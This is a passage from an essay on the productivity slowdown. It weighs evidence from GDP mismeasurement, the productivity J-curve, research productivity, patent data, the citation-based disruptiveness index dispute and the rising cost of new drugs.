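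More importantly, GDP has also never included this kind of benefit for older goods. In the same surveys, people put electricity and running water at home among the things they would least like to lose. Most American homes got both between 1890 and 1970. If economists add the uncounted benefits of search engines to recent growth, they should also add those of taps and light bulbs to earlier growth, which might well make the slowdown look worse. Gordon makes this argument in his 2016 book.

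Byrne and colleagues object on more technical grounds. They argue that watching free videos mainly uses the viewer's own time, so, like playing football with one's children, it makes people happier without making the economy more productive. They are right that productivity statistics are not meant to measure such benefits. But the stagnation thesis is about technology, and a technology that improves people's leisure is still progress.

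### What about the 1970s?

Most of these tests concern the slowdown after 2004. There is less evidence on the more important slowdown after 1973. The economist Zvi Griliches pointed out in 1994 that the earlier slowdown was concentrated in industries whose output is hard to measure, which is the best reason to suspect that some of it was a measurement error. The late Harvard economist Martin Feldstein thought official figures might substantially understate productivity growth, but he was referring to the whole sixty years to 2017, and a constant error throughout that period would not make growth appear to slow.

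The error in official price statistics did not change suddenly, at least for information technology. By the broadest research index that Byrne and colleagues used, official figures overstated growth in IT prices by about 4 percentage points a year in both 1947–1978 and 1978–1995. The error mattered more in the later period because IT equipment's share of business investment doubled from 12% to 24%, but it still affected too little of the economy to explain the 0.8-point slowdown. Measurement error may account for some of the 1970s slowdown, but nobody has found an error large enough to account for most of it.

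### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) gives a different reason to expect misleading figures. A firm gets little from a general-purpose technology until it has retrained its staff and redesigned its work. This effort is an investment, but statisticians rarely record it as one.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output a year. If ten of them spend a year redesigning the firm's work around AI, the other 90 produce 90 units, and recorded output per worker falls by 10%. Statisticians don't count the better way of working as output, although, as Syverson notes in his 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, they would have counted a new office building if the ten had put one up.

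The following year all 100 employees return to their usual jobs and, because of the redesign, produce 112 units. Recorded output per worker rises by 24%, although the firm is only 12% more productive than it was before the redesign. Recorded TFP is now too high as well. The redesign is a form of capital, and some of the extra 12 units are the return on it. Since nobody recorded that capital, growth accounting attributes its return to technology. On a graph, recorded productivity dips below true productivity and later rises above it, roughly forming a J.

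Syverson cites the electric motor as a precedent, drawing on the economic historian Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still drove less than 5% of American factory machinery. Many owners who bought a motor used it to turn the same overhead shafts that a steam engine had turned, with belts running down to each machine. The large gains came once factories gave every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move into lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. It took until around 1920 for electricity to supply about half of factory power, and manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the decade that followed. David estimated that the spread of motors could account for about half of that acceleration.

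The history shows that a long delay is possible, but not how much output statisticians miss in the meantime, since a technology can also be slow to pay off because few firms have adopted it. For computers and other recent technologies, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that true TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 0.3 points a year, which would explain only about a quarter of the drop in TFP growth even if there had been no error before 2004.

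Slow measured growth may not count against the J-curve theory, though the theory has other implications that researchers can check. Syverson warns that measured growth may stay low for more than a decade while a technology is already bringing benefits. If so, anyone could use the theory to explain away any disappointing decade.

According to the J-curve argument, output statistics miss the investment firms make when they reorganise around a new technology. This makes growth look too slow only while the share of firms' effort that goes into reorganising is rising. If that share is constant, recorded output is too low by the same percentage every year, and its growth rate is correct. To hide 0.8 percentage points of growth a year for forty years, unrecorded investment would have to rise from nothing to more than a quarter of everything the country produces. Nobody has found anything like that,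 so the J-curve can't explain the whole slowdown since the 1970s. It is a much better explanation for a few weak years at the start of a new technology.

Researchers can also test the hidden-investment explanation on individual firms. If it is right, firms that reorganise around AI should at first be less productive than similar firms and later more productive. If those that finished reorganising early are still no more productive than similar firms several years later, their effort was not a hidden investment.

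Brynjolfsson also claims that the "harvest phase" is beginning, so if productivity growth falls back to 1.5% for the rest of the decade, he will have been wrong at least about the timing. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that he co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

### Looking at the machines themselves

Another way to check for stagnation is to ignore GDP and measure how fast machines have improved. In a 2016 post on Nintil, José Luis Ricón collected charts of computers, power stations, solar panels, engines, aircraft and household appliances. Some technologies had levelled off, and the cost of developing a new drug had risen. But many technologies were still improving, and Ricón saw no general break around 1970.

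Several of the trends have continued. In today's money, solar panels cost over $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s and less than 30 cents in 2024. Lithium-ion battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and a little over $100 in 2025. Reading a person's complete DNA cost roughly $1 million in 2008 and $1,000 in 2015, and the cheapest machines can now do it for about $100.

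Aircraft speed is Thiel's favourite example of stagnation. A Boeing 787 cruises at about 560 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the Boeing 707 that entered service in 1958. But new airliners burn over 40% less fuel per passenger than those of the late 1960s. Airlines began paying for efficiency instead of speed, so whether aircraft appear to have stagnated depends on which of the two is measured.

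Ricón's evidence is strong against the claim that everything outside computing stood still, but weaker against the claim that progress as a whole slowed. Engineers tend to keep long records of things that are improving, so the collection may make recent progress look better than it was. A huge improvement in one technology can also have a small effect on the economy. Americans spend about 2% of GDP on electricity, so halving its price would give them a one-time gain of about 1% of GDP. They would still be getting the same electricity as before, whereas a family that first got electricity in 1920 could do things it had never been able to do.

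In reply, Jason Crawford distinguishes steady improvement in existing technologies from new revolutions. By his count, the number of revolutions going on at once fell after 1970. As Ricón himself said, his charts can't settle this, because a technology has to exist before anyone can plot its progress. Ricón also observed that a technology typically improves at a steady rate until it reaches its limits and something else replaces it, which means that long-run progress depends on a supply of new technologies.

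In a later Nintil essay, *The Great Stagnation*, Ricón accepts that TFP growth has slowed but denies that this proves a problem with research. Institutions might have got worse at using inventions, for example. He thinks the phrase "great stagnation" misleads people into looking for a single cause, and he would rather ask why each lagging field is slow. That is sensible advice for someone who wants to speed up work on flying cars or cancer, but it doesn't answer Crawford's argument.

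Ricón's examples give some reason to question Crawford's count. Practical DNA sequencing dates from 1977 and the commercial lithium-ion battery from 1991, so both are new technologies from the supposedly stagnant period. Solar power supplied almost none of the world's electricity in 2005 and about 7% in 2024. If solar panels and batteries displace most fossil fuels, historians will probably say that an energy revolution was under way by the 2010s. But for the decades between 1970 and 2010, Crawford's description fits better. Many machines improved steadily in those years, but few changed daily life as much as electricity or the car had.

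Performance charts also leave out the effort behind the gains. Chips improved for decades at the pace known as Moore's law, but chipmakers needed more and more researchers to maintain that pace.

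## Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. It found similar declines in research productivity in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole. The paper, published in its final form in 2020, has become the standard evidence that research yields less per researcher. A large 2026 analysis of American patents seems to point the other way.

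### Counting researchers

The method rests on one equation:

*growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers*

Economists infer research productivity by dividing growth by the number of researchers. If ten researchers produce growth of 2% a year, and decades later it takes twenty to produce the same 2%, research productivity has halved. The measure also falls when something else slows growth, such as firms' reluctance to adopt inventions.

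Bloom and his co-authors divided research spending by the pay of a skilled worker, which gives the number of people the money could have hired. They used spending rather than a count of researchers because laboratories also pay for equipment and materials. Matt Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review of the evidence for the OECD. An industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when scientists earn $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when they earn $80,000 (all figures are adjusted for inflation). Adjusting only for inflation would suggest that research had quadrupled, but the industry has 1,000 effective researchers in both years because scientists' pay also quadrupled.

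For computer chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, halving roughly every ten years. The fall ranges from 8-fold under the narrowest industry-wide definition of chip research spending to 26-fold under the broadest. Counting only Intel's spending gives a fall of almost 350-fold, but this mostly reflects Intel's own growth, because in 1971 it was a young company with 0.4% of the industry's research budget.

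The same calculation for the whole American economy uses TFP growth as the output. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity, which is TFP growth divided by research effort, has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Most of that decline comes from the increase in research effort, which didn't make growth any faster. TFP growth itself fell by a little less than half (23 divided by 41 is 0.56).

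Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. For corn, research on better seeds rose 23-fold from 1969 to 2009, and research productivity fell by a factor of 52. When research on pesticides and herbicides is included, research effort rose 5-fold and research productivity fell by a factor of 12. By this broader measure, cotton was the only one of the four crops for which research productivity rose, by about two thirds.

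Research productivity was harder to measure in medicine. Bloom and colleagues used years of life saved as the output and the number of published papers or clinical trials as the effort. In 1985 Americans gained more than eight years of life per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial, and in 2006 they gained just over one. But scientists have strong career reasons to publish more, so publications may have risen faster than real effort. The result also depends on how effort is measured. Between 1975 and 2006, research productivity for cancer fell almost 5-fold when effort was measured by trials but only 1.2-fold when it was measured by papers. Productivity rose until the mid-1980s before falling, which suggests that a field can become easier for a while. The number of new drugs per research dollar is a better-documented medical example.

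Data on individual products and data on the whole economy each address a weakness in the other. Economy-wide figures might show only that researchers were working on more products, with no more people on each one. The chip and crop figures count against this, because research effort on those products rose enormously. Product-level figures, however, can miss progress from new technologies. The critics Guzey and Rischel argued in 2021 that each technology may become harder to improve while inventors move on to new ones, building cars instead of breeding faster horses. Economy-wide TFP includes the gains from new technologies, and research productivity measured with it still declines, though TFP also changes for reasons unrelated to research.

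Chip research has had one of the steepest falls in productivity, but the smallest fall per doubling of output. By the study's estimates, each doubling of chip density lowered research productivity by only about 13%, whereas each doubling of American TFP lowers it by about 90%. Chip research became so much less productive because the industry doubled chip density more than twenty times in 43 years. Firms kept funding the research because better chips were so valuable. The gap between the two rates also affects how far AI research could accelerate itself.

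### Percentages or steps?

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses "harder" to mean that a constant amount of research no longer produces a constant percentage improvement each year. The paper acknowledges that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Research can appear to be getting less productive when progress is measured in percentages rather than absolute amounts. Clancy points out that American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose from about 100 bushels an acre to 150, gaining around 1.5 bushels or a little more each year. A gain of 1.5 bushels is 1.5% of 100 but only 1% of 150, so research productivity fell by a third if measured by percentage growth but stayed the same if measured in bushels.

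The table shows the larger cases by both measures. A step is the percentage multiplied by the level the technology has reached. The last two rows are based on assumed average growth of 1.5% a year in yields and TFP.

| Case | Research effort | Research productivity, counting percentages | Research productivity, counting steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold | Up about 160,000-fold |
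| Corn, including crop protection, 1969–2009 | Up 5-fold | Down 12-fold | Down about 7-fold |
| American economy, 1930s–2000s | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold | Down about 14-fold |

Research productivity in chips rises rather than falls when progress is measured in absolute gains instead of percentages. Chip density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so a 1% improvement in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971. For corn and the whole economy, research productivity falls by either measure, though less steeply in absolute terms. Critics of percentage measures therefore have a good case on chips, but their objection doesn't account for the economy-wide decline.

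Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the study, questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. One reason to use it is that the economists were testing an assumption found in many growth models, that a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a fixed percentage forever. In such a model, a permanent research subsidy would raise the growth rate permanently. The assumption also has some logic. An idea that cuts every firm's costs by 1% saves more money in a large economy than in a small one, so a steady flow of such ideas would produce steady percentage growth. It is less obvious why a steady flow of plant-breeding ideas should raise yields by a larger number of bushels per acre each year.

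The stagnation thesis is about percentage growth. Gordon reports annual growth rates for output per hour, so an economy that added the same dollar amount to output per hour every year would show a slowdown on his measure. Percentages are therefore the right measure for testing whether research explains that slowdown, but a poor guide to whether scientists have become worse at their jobs.

### Why research might have become harder

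The simplest explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first. In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum modelled research as a random search in which a new technique is useful only if it beats the best one so far. If every attempt is a draw from the same pool, the tenth attempt has a one in ten chance of being the best yet, and the thousandth has a one in a thousand chance. Equally capable researchers can therefore find improvements less often over time. The model assumes that the pool never changes, but new instruments or fields can add to it. The improvement in cancer research productivity before the mid-1980s may be an example.

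Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern, proposed a different mechanism, the "burden of knowledge". As a field grows, newcomers must learn more before they can add anything. They start later, specialise more narrowly and need more colleagues to cover what they don't know. In 2009 he showed that inventors were getting their first patents at later ages and working in larger teams, as this theory predicts.

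Longer training can explain only a small part of the decline. Someone who starts inventing at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses five working years out of forty, or an eighth of a career. Larger teams could matter more, since if an invention needs four people instead of two, output per person falls by half. But teams may also have grown because equipment became more expensive or because funders prefer large projects. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) notes that Jones did not use data to link the changes in age and team size to national output.

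A third possibility is that the average researcher has become less able. The share of Americans working in research has tripled since the 1960s, and if the most talented people were already there, the newcomers would lower the average. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) uses earnings to estimate the size of this effect. People who left research for other graduate jobs had earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin are weaker than average. The paper combines such comparisons with the growth in graduate numbers and the widening spread of graduates' pay, and estimates that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Most of the fall came from the expansion of universities, while researchers' share of all graduates shrank.

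By Bloom's figures, research productivity fell 8-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s. If researchers' ability halved, that would explain a factor of two, leaving a 4-fold fall. This comparison is rough because Bloom's method already gives less weight to badly paid researchers. That correction may be too small, though. The method divides research spending by average graduate pay, so if weaker graduates pulled that average down, it overstates the number of effective researchers. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate is also uncertain, because they treat pay as a measure of ability and had to use census data to reconstruct figures from before the early 1990s, when their detailed survey of researchers' earnings begins.

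This explanation is more hopeful than the other two because the average stops falling once the share of people in research stops rising, whereas easy discoveries, once made, can't be made again. Allowing for this raises the long-run annual growth rate that a standard model predicts by about half a percentage point, nearly doubling it.

The conditions for research may also have worsened. Clancy lists large companies' retreat from basic science, the ageing of the scientific workforce and universities' use of citations to judge scientists. Established firms may also spend more on defensive research, which is meant more to protect their market position than to improve anything. If these explanations are right, a society might be able to reverse part of the decline.

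### The evidence from patents

Fort and her four co-authors object to Bloom's team inferring the number of ideas from growth. The magazine Asterisk illustrates the problem with seeds. If breeders keep producing better corn but farmers don't plant it, yields will stall and the breeders will look unproductive. Fort's team therefore measured the link from research to ideas separately from the link from ideas to growth, using patents as a proxy for ideas. They matched patents to Census Bureau records of American private employers from 1977 to 2021.

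They found no decline in the first link, from research spending to patents. Inflation-adjusted research spending almost tripled between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s, and the number of patents per research dollar rose by about half. Among publicly listed companies, which much earlier work relied on, the number of patents per research dollar ended the period slightly lower than it began. Firms also got more patents from additional spending. A 10% increase in research spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents at the start of the period and about 4.6% more by the end.

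The second link, between patents and growth in sales per worker, did not weaken either. In 1977–1982, when a firm's stock of patents grew by an extra 10 percentage points over five years, its sales per worker typically grew by an extra 1.2 points. In 2012–2017 the figure was 3.7 points. But the growth that remained after allowing for each firm's patents, size and age rose until the early 1990s and then declined steadily, which explains the paper's title.

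That title overstates what the data can support. This remaining growth fell from a peak, but only to about its 1977–1982 level by the end of the period. Part of the peak came from a change in the records, which first covered finance fully in 1992. The data begin in 1977, so they can't show what caused the slowdown of the early 1970s.

Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, and a change in patent law or legal strategy can produce more patents from the same amount of invention. Fort and colleagues tried to remove the effect of such changes by estimating how many patents firms obtained in each period for a given amount of research. That number clearly declined over time in only two of 18 versions of the estimate. But one of those two is the most direct version, which compares patents granted with research spending at both listed and private firms.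 The other versions use citations or high-impact patents, measure research effort indirectly through payroll, or cover only listed companies.

The link between patents and growth has not weakened, which is good evidence against the worry that firms now patent trivial inventions. "Breakthrough" patents are those whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Their number per research dollar surged with personal computers and the internet, then fell sharply, but still ended above its starting level. This fits the stagnation thesis better than it may seem to, because inventors may have remained productive largely by moving into computing. Manufacturers' share of breakthroughs fell from 73% to 12%, while companies in software, telecommunications and data processing accounted for 37% by the 2010s.

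### Can both be right?

Patents per researcher can rise while research productivity, in Bloom's sense, falls. Suppose a country has 100 patents and 10 researchers, who add 10 patents a year. Its stock of patents grows by 10% a year, or one percentage point per researcher. Decades later it has 1,000 patents and 30 researchers, who add 45 a year. Each researcher now produces 50% more patents than before, but the stock grows by only 4.5% a year, or 0.15 points per researcher, so research productivity has fallen by 85%.

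Fort and her co-authors acknowledge that their estimates imply that more research brings more patents each year, but not that the stock of patents grows at a faster percentage rate. They add that the national stock of patents did grow faster over the period, which counts against the simple view that ideas are running out. But research productivity, as Bloom defines it, would have stayed constant only if that growth rate had risen in proportion to research effort.

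Fort's team and Bloom's team adjusted research spending differently, but that doesn't explain their disagreement. Fort's team adjusted for consumer prices, while Bloom's team divided by skilled workers' pay. Skilled workers' pay has generally risen faster than prices, so using it in the Fort team's calculation would give fewer researchers and make patents per researcher rise even more.

*The rising returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) offers another way to reconcile the findings. Using data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, Ando and colleagues estimated that each firm's research became much more effective at raising its own output. But rivals' research became more effective too, so innovations became obsolete sooner and added less to productivity growth. A company can earn a high return by replacing a competitor's two-year-old product even if customers gain little.

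If invention is healthy, something else must have held firms back since the early 1990s. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* lists possible causes, including slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest, slower workforce growth, and large companies using political influence to keep rivals out. (Nathan Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors, works there.) Asterisk favors the explanation that markets have stopped rewarding the best firms. It cites research showing that less productive firms have gained market share, and an earlier draft of Fort's paper, which found that the average patent's stock-market value had fallen. However, patents would also lose value if the ideas behind them were getting worse.

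Clancy's review predates the patent study, but some of its evidence doesn't depend on patents or TFP. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of Nobel prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine went to discoveries published in the previous twenty years. The share is now closer to 50%. A growing backlog of older discoveries that deserve a prize could also explain the drop. In a separate survey, scientists compared pairs of prizewinning discoveries and showed no clear preference for recent ones, even though far more scientists work today.

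Clancy found that constant percentage improvement takes more and more research in nearly every measure he reviewed. Studies of firms in China and Germany found the same. The patent results don't overturn this pattern, but they weaken the common conclusion that inventors are running out of things to invent, because growth can also fall short due to what happens after something is invented.

### Does harder research mean slower progress?

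Progress need not slow as research gets harder, because a growing economy can afford more researchers. Jason Crawford argues that difficulty alone can't explain a slowdown that began around 1970. Ideas have presumably been getting harder to find since people first made tools, yet growth sped up enormously between 1700 and 1950. In the twentieth century, either research must have started getting harder more quickly, or societies must have become worse at compensating for it.

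Bloom's figures imply that growth in American research effort slowed from about 5% a year between the 1930s and the 1980s to about 2.5% a year between then and the early 2000s. If research productivity keeps falling, slower growth in research effort should eventually slow economic growth, and Bloom and his co-authors suggest that this may have contributed to the slowdown of the 2000s. This explanation fits the drop of the early 1970s less well, because research effort had been rising quickly until then. The figures also leave out foreign researchers, whose discoveries Americans use.

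Tyler Cowen and Ben Southwood's *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* (2019) found that measures of progress per person mostly show a slowdown, while measures of total progress mostly do not. World output, for example, was growing by 3% to 4% a year, faster than in earlier centuries, though much of that was catch-up growth in poorer countries.

Adding researchers can't offset falling research productivity indefinitely. If 1% of a workforce of constant size does research and the number of researchers doubles every 13 years, the whole workforce will be doing research in about 86 years. After that, research effort can grow only as fast as the population, and birth rates are falling in most of the world. Better tools could ease the limit by letting each scientist do more, but tools improved throughout the period Bloom studied and research productivity still fell.

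## Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

Papers and patents are probably becoming less disruptive, but by much less than a famous study reported. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, Nature, 2023) found that new work had become far less likely to make earlier work obsolete. The finding came up in congressional hearings and White House speeches, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park now works. Critics have since traced most of the measured decline to references missing from databases.

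### How the index works

When a discovery replaces earlier work, later researchers tend to cite the discovery and stop citing what came before it. The disruptiveness index, which its inventors call the CD index, uses this habit to score a paper or patent. Researchers look at the papers that appear over the next five years and count three groups:

- F: papers that cite the paper in question and none of its sources
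- B: papers that cite both the paper and at least one of its sources
- R: papers that cite at least one of its sources and ignore the paper itself

*disruptiveness index = (F − B) / (F + B + R)*

If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 2, the index is (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. The index ranges from −1, when every later work counted cites both the paper and its sources, to 1, when every one cites the paper but not its sources.

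James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix scores 0.62 on the index. Walter Kohn and Lu Sham's 1965 method for calculating how electrons behave in materials scores −0.22, because it built on a theorem that people kept citing. Both papers contributed to Nobel prizes, so a low score doesn't mean a paper was unimportant. The score can also be wrong about whether a discovery was disruptive. David Baltimore's 1970 finding that some viruses copy their RNA into DNA upset a common belief about how genetic information flows, yet it scores −0.55.

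### The 2023 study

Park and colleagues studied about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million American patents from 1976 to 2010. The average disruption score for papers fell from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. Between 1980 and 2010, the average for patents fell from 0.38 to 0.03 in drugs and medicine and from 0.30 to 0.06 in computing and communications.

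The decline also appeared in four other databases, in two variants of the index, in the most prestigious journals and among Nobel-winning papers. Reference lists have grown longer, which can by itself lower a paper's score because later papers have more chances to cite one of its sources. In the example above, if a longer list raises R from 2 to 12, the score drops from 0.4 to 0.2. The researchers adjusted for this in several ways and still found a steep decline.

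But the early scores look suspiciously high. An average of 0.52 would mean that the social-science papers of 1945 were nearly as disruptive as the discovery of the double helix. According to the blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), Jens Newig and colleagues argue in a 2026 article that high scores in the social sciences usually come from relabelled ideas, missing citations and researchers ignoring other subfields.

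### Missing references

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, showed that any cited paper scores exactly 1 when the database is missing its reference list. If the references are deleted in the same example, the two papers that cited only the sources drop out of the count, and the two that cited both now seem to cite the paper alone. F becomes 8, B and R become zero, and the score rises from 0.4 to 8/8, or 1. A single later citation is enough to give a paper with a missing list a higher score than the double helix paper.

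Papers without recorded references make up a larger share of papers from the early years, so they can lower the average score over time on their own. If 20% of one year's papers score 1 by mistake and the rest average zero, that year's average is 0.2. If the share of papers with mistaken scores later falls to 2%, the average falls to 0.02 even though science hasn't changed.

A bug in charting software helped hide the problem. It dropped every item that scored exactly 1 (972,161 papers and 142,362 patents) from the 2023 study's graphs of the score distribution, though the main analysis included them. Holst and colleagues checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that scored 1 and had no recorded references. They found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents.

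The patent data that Park's team used begin in 1976, so a patent from 1980 that drew on inventions of the 1960s appears to have few or no sources. When Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder restored the older citations, the average disruption score for 1980 fell from 0.39 to 0.09, and the average for 2005 was 0.04, according to the University of Basel's *Research has lost none of its innovative drive*. They had already reported in a preprint, *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023), that the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980, especially in information technology.

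### The reply

Nature published a comment by Holst's team and a reply by Park's team on 12 August 2026. The comment's title is milder than the 2024 preprint's, stating only that dataset artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. Holst's university, Vrije Universiteit Brussel, complains that publication took almost three years. Vincent Ginis, who led the research there, says that nearly all of the decline disappears after correction, but that this doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

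Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) acknowledge the charting error in a preprint of their response, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, but say it didn't affect their analysis. They also object to the critics' data, much of which came from the SciSciNet database. About a fifth of the items they could classify were not research, including editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 Dr. Seuss books, which wouldn't be expected to cite anything.

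Park's team mainly used Web of Science, a commercial database that labels document types better. Of the 100 papers that Holst's team looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. The check on papers is therefore poor evidence of errors in the original study, but the check on patents is better evidence because both teams used the same patent database.

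But even with cleaner data, the decline is smaller than originally reported. Both teams ran a regression that treats items with no recorded references separately. The table shows how much the index fell with and without that correction.

| Data | Fall with the 2023 study's adjustments | Fall after also correcting for empty reference lists |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in Web of Science, 1945–2010 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
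| Papers in SciSciNet, 1945–2010 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| American patents, 1980–2010 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

About four fifths of the decline in papers' disruptiveness disappears in either database, so the dispute over *For Dummies* guides matters less than it seems.

Park and colleagues argue that the remaining fall is large. A drop of 0.08 is nearly as big as the 0.09 gap between the average paper and the average Nobel-winning paper, and a rise of that size would lift a middle-ranking paper above 93% of the others. But scores bunch so tightly around zero that a small change moves a paper a long way up the rankings, and such a small gap between Nobel-winning and average papers suggests that the index is a weak guide to importance. The decline is also statistically significant, but with 22 million papers almost any difference would be.

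The true decline in papers' disruptiveness could be somewhat larger than 0.08. Some important papers cite nothing, such as Dennis Gabor's 1948 paper introducing holography, and the correction excludes them along with papers whose references are missing by mistake. The decline could also be smaller, because the correction covers only empty reference lists, not lists that are missing some entries. That probably explains why Macher and his co-authors, who restored the missing citations, found that the disruptiveness of patents fell by only 0.05 between 1980 and 2005.

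Longer reference lists may explain some of the remaining decline. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), Alexander Petersen and two co-authors argue that growth in publishing and citing lowers the average score regardless of what scientists discover. The Economist reports that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015 in their reanalysis. But the data in the reanalysis start in 1995, long after the steepest part of the decline.

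### The other studies

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies with evidence on the trend and says that a "large majority" found a decline, without giving an exact number. Most apply some version of the citation index to papers or patents, in fields from physics to plastic surgery. Others cover American court cases, cars, mobile phones, Brazilian forró music and Japanese woodblock prints.

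The inventory lists eight studies that found disruptiveness holding steady, rebounding or rising in at least part of their data. Fetal surgery research has become more disruptive since the 1970s. AI research papers became less disruptive until 2014, then more disruptive as deep learning took over the field. These exceptions are some evidence that the index picks up real changes, since a fault in the data would more likely push every field in the same direction.

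The five compilers, who include Park, Leahey and Funk, have a stake in the dispute. Seven of the 105 studies are their own, including the 2023 study and the response to Holst. They count Holst's paper as evidence of a decline because its tables still show a small fall. That is literally correct, but the two sides disagree about the size of the decline, and counting studies can't resolve that.

INSEAD calls the studies "independent", but the inventory lists 27 that used Microsoft Academic Graph or SciSciNet, which derives from it. If many studies share the same faulty records, their agreement adds little evidence. Park's team also can't easily dismiss SciSciNet as unreliable when critics use it, then count other studies that use it as confirmation.

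### Measures that don't use citations

For each field and year, Park's team also calculated the share of word pairs in titles that had never appeared together in an earlier title from that field. The share fell steeply. But the list of earlier titles started out empty, so almost any pair counted as new at first, and a pair became less likely to count as the list grew.

They also found that the words in paper titles became less varied. The number of different words, divided by the total number of words, fell by between 76% and 88%, depending on the field. But this ratio tends to fall as a body of text grows, because more of the words have already been used. The number of papers rose enormously over the period, so neither measure is good evidence that science became less original.

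Other researchers have compared the wording of patents, with mixed results. According to the inventory by Wu and colleagues, Donald Bowen and his co-authors found in 2019 that the disruptive potential of American patents had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. A 2025 study by Alex Yang found that a text-based measure of breakthroughs rose and fell with the economy while the citation index declined steadily. The number of breakthrough patents that Fort's team counted didn't decline steadily either.

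The inventory also includes measures of business competition, such as James Bessen's calculation of how often a rival displaces one of the top firms in an industry. Displacement became more common from 1970 until the late 1990s, but by the 2010s it was less than half as likely as at that peak. This is better evidence about the power of large companies than about invention, and the timing is very different from that of the decline in papers' disruptiveness.

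Asking experts to judge discoveries directly would avoid most of these problems, but such evidence is scarce. The survey of scientists in Clancy's review doesn't suggest a collapse in the quality of the best work, though it covers only discoveries that won prizes.

### What would a real decline show?

The average disruptiveness of papers and patents can fall without any drop in the number of important discoveries. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant while the total grew. Suppose a field goes from publishing 1,000 papers a year to 10,000, and 50 are highly disruptive in both cases. The share drops from 5% to 0.5%, but the field overturns old ideas as often as before. Each paper achieves less on average, which fits the evidence of falling research productivity.

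Research can make progress without being disruptive. Scientists can learn a great deal by extending a theory that works, and a field with sound foundations has less to overturn. The index also doesn't show the cause of a decline. Larger teams, cautious funding and pressure to publish minor papers could all lower the average.

The timing of the decline that Park and colleagues found does not fit the stagnation thesis well. In their regression tables, the average score for papers fell by 0.27 between 1945 and 2010, before any adjustment. More than half of that fall came by 1954 and about three quarters by 1970, during the decades when American productivity was growing fastest. After 1970 the average fell by only 0.06, or by about 0.02 in Holst's corrected figures. Discoveries can take decades to affect the economy, so an early decline in science might have contributed to a later slowdown in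 technology. But correcting for missing references removes most of that early decline.

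## Why did new drugs become so costly to develop?

In 2010 drug companies spent about 100 times as much on research for each new medicine as they had in 1950, after adjusting for inflation. Jack Scannell, a neuroscientist turned drug-industry analyst, described the trend with three colleagues in 2012 and named it Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. They found that the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years. The decline stopped around 2010, but most of it has not been reversed.

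The number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research halved every nine years, a decline of about 7% a year, or a factor of about 100 over sixty years. By 2010 the average new drug took $2.17 billion of research spending, including the cost of failures, according to *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry* on the blog Soft Machines. That implies a little over $20 million in 1950, adjusted for inflation.

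The FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010, according to Scannell's OECD essay *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, so the decline in drugs per dollar came from rising spending rather than fewer approvals. Drugs are therefore good evidence that research yields less per dollar, but weaker evidence that medical invention slowed. The hundredfold figure also exaggerates the growth in research effort, because it doesn't account for the rise in researchers' pay.

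### Four causes

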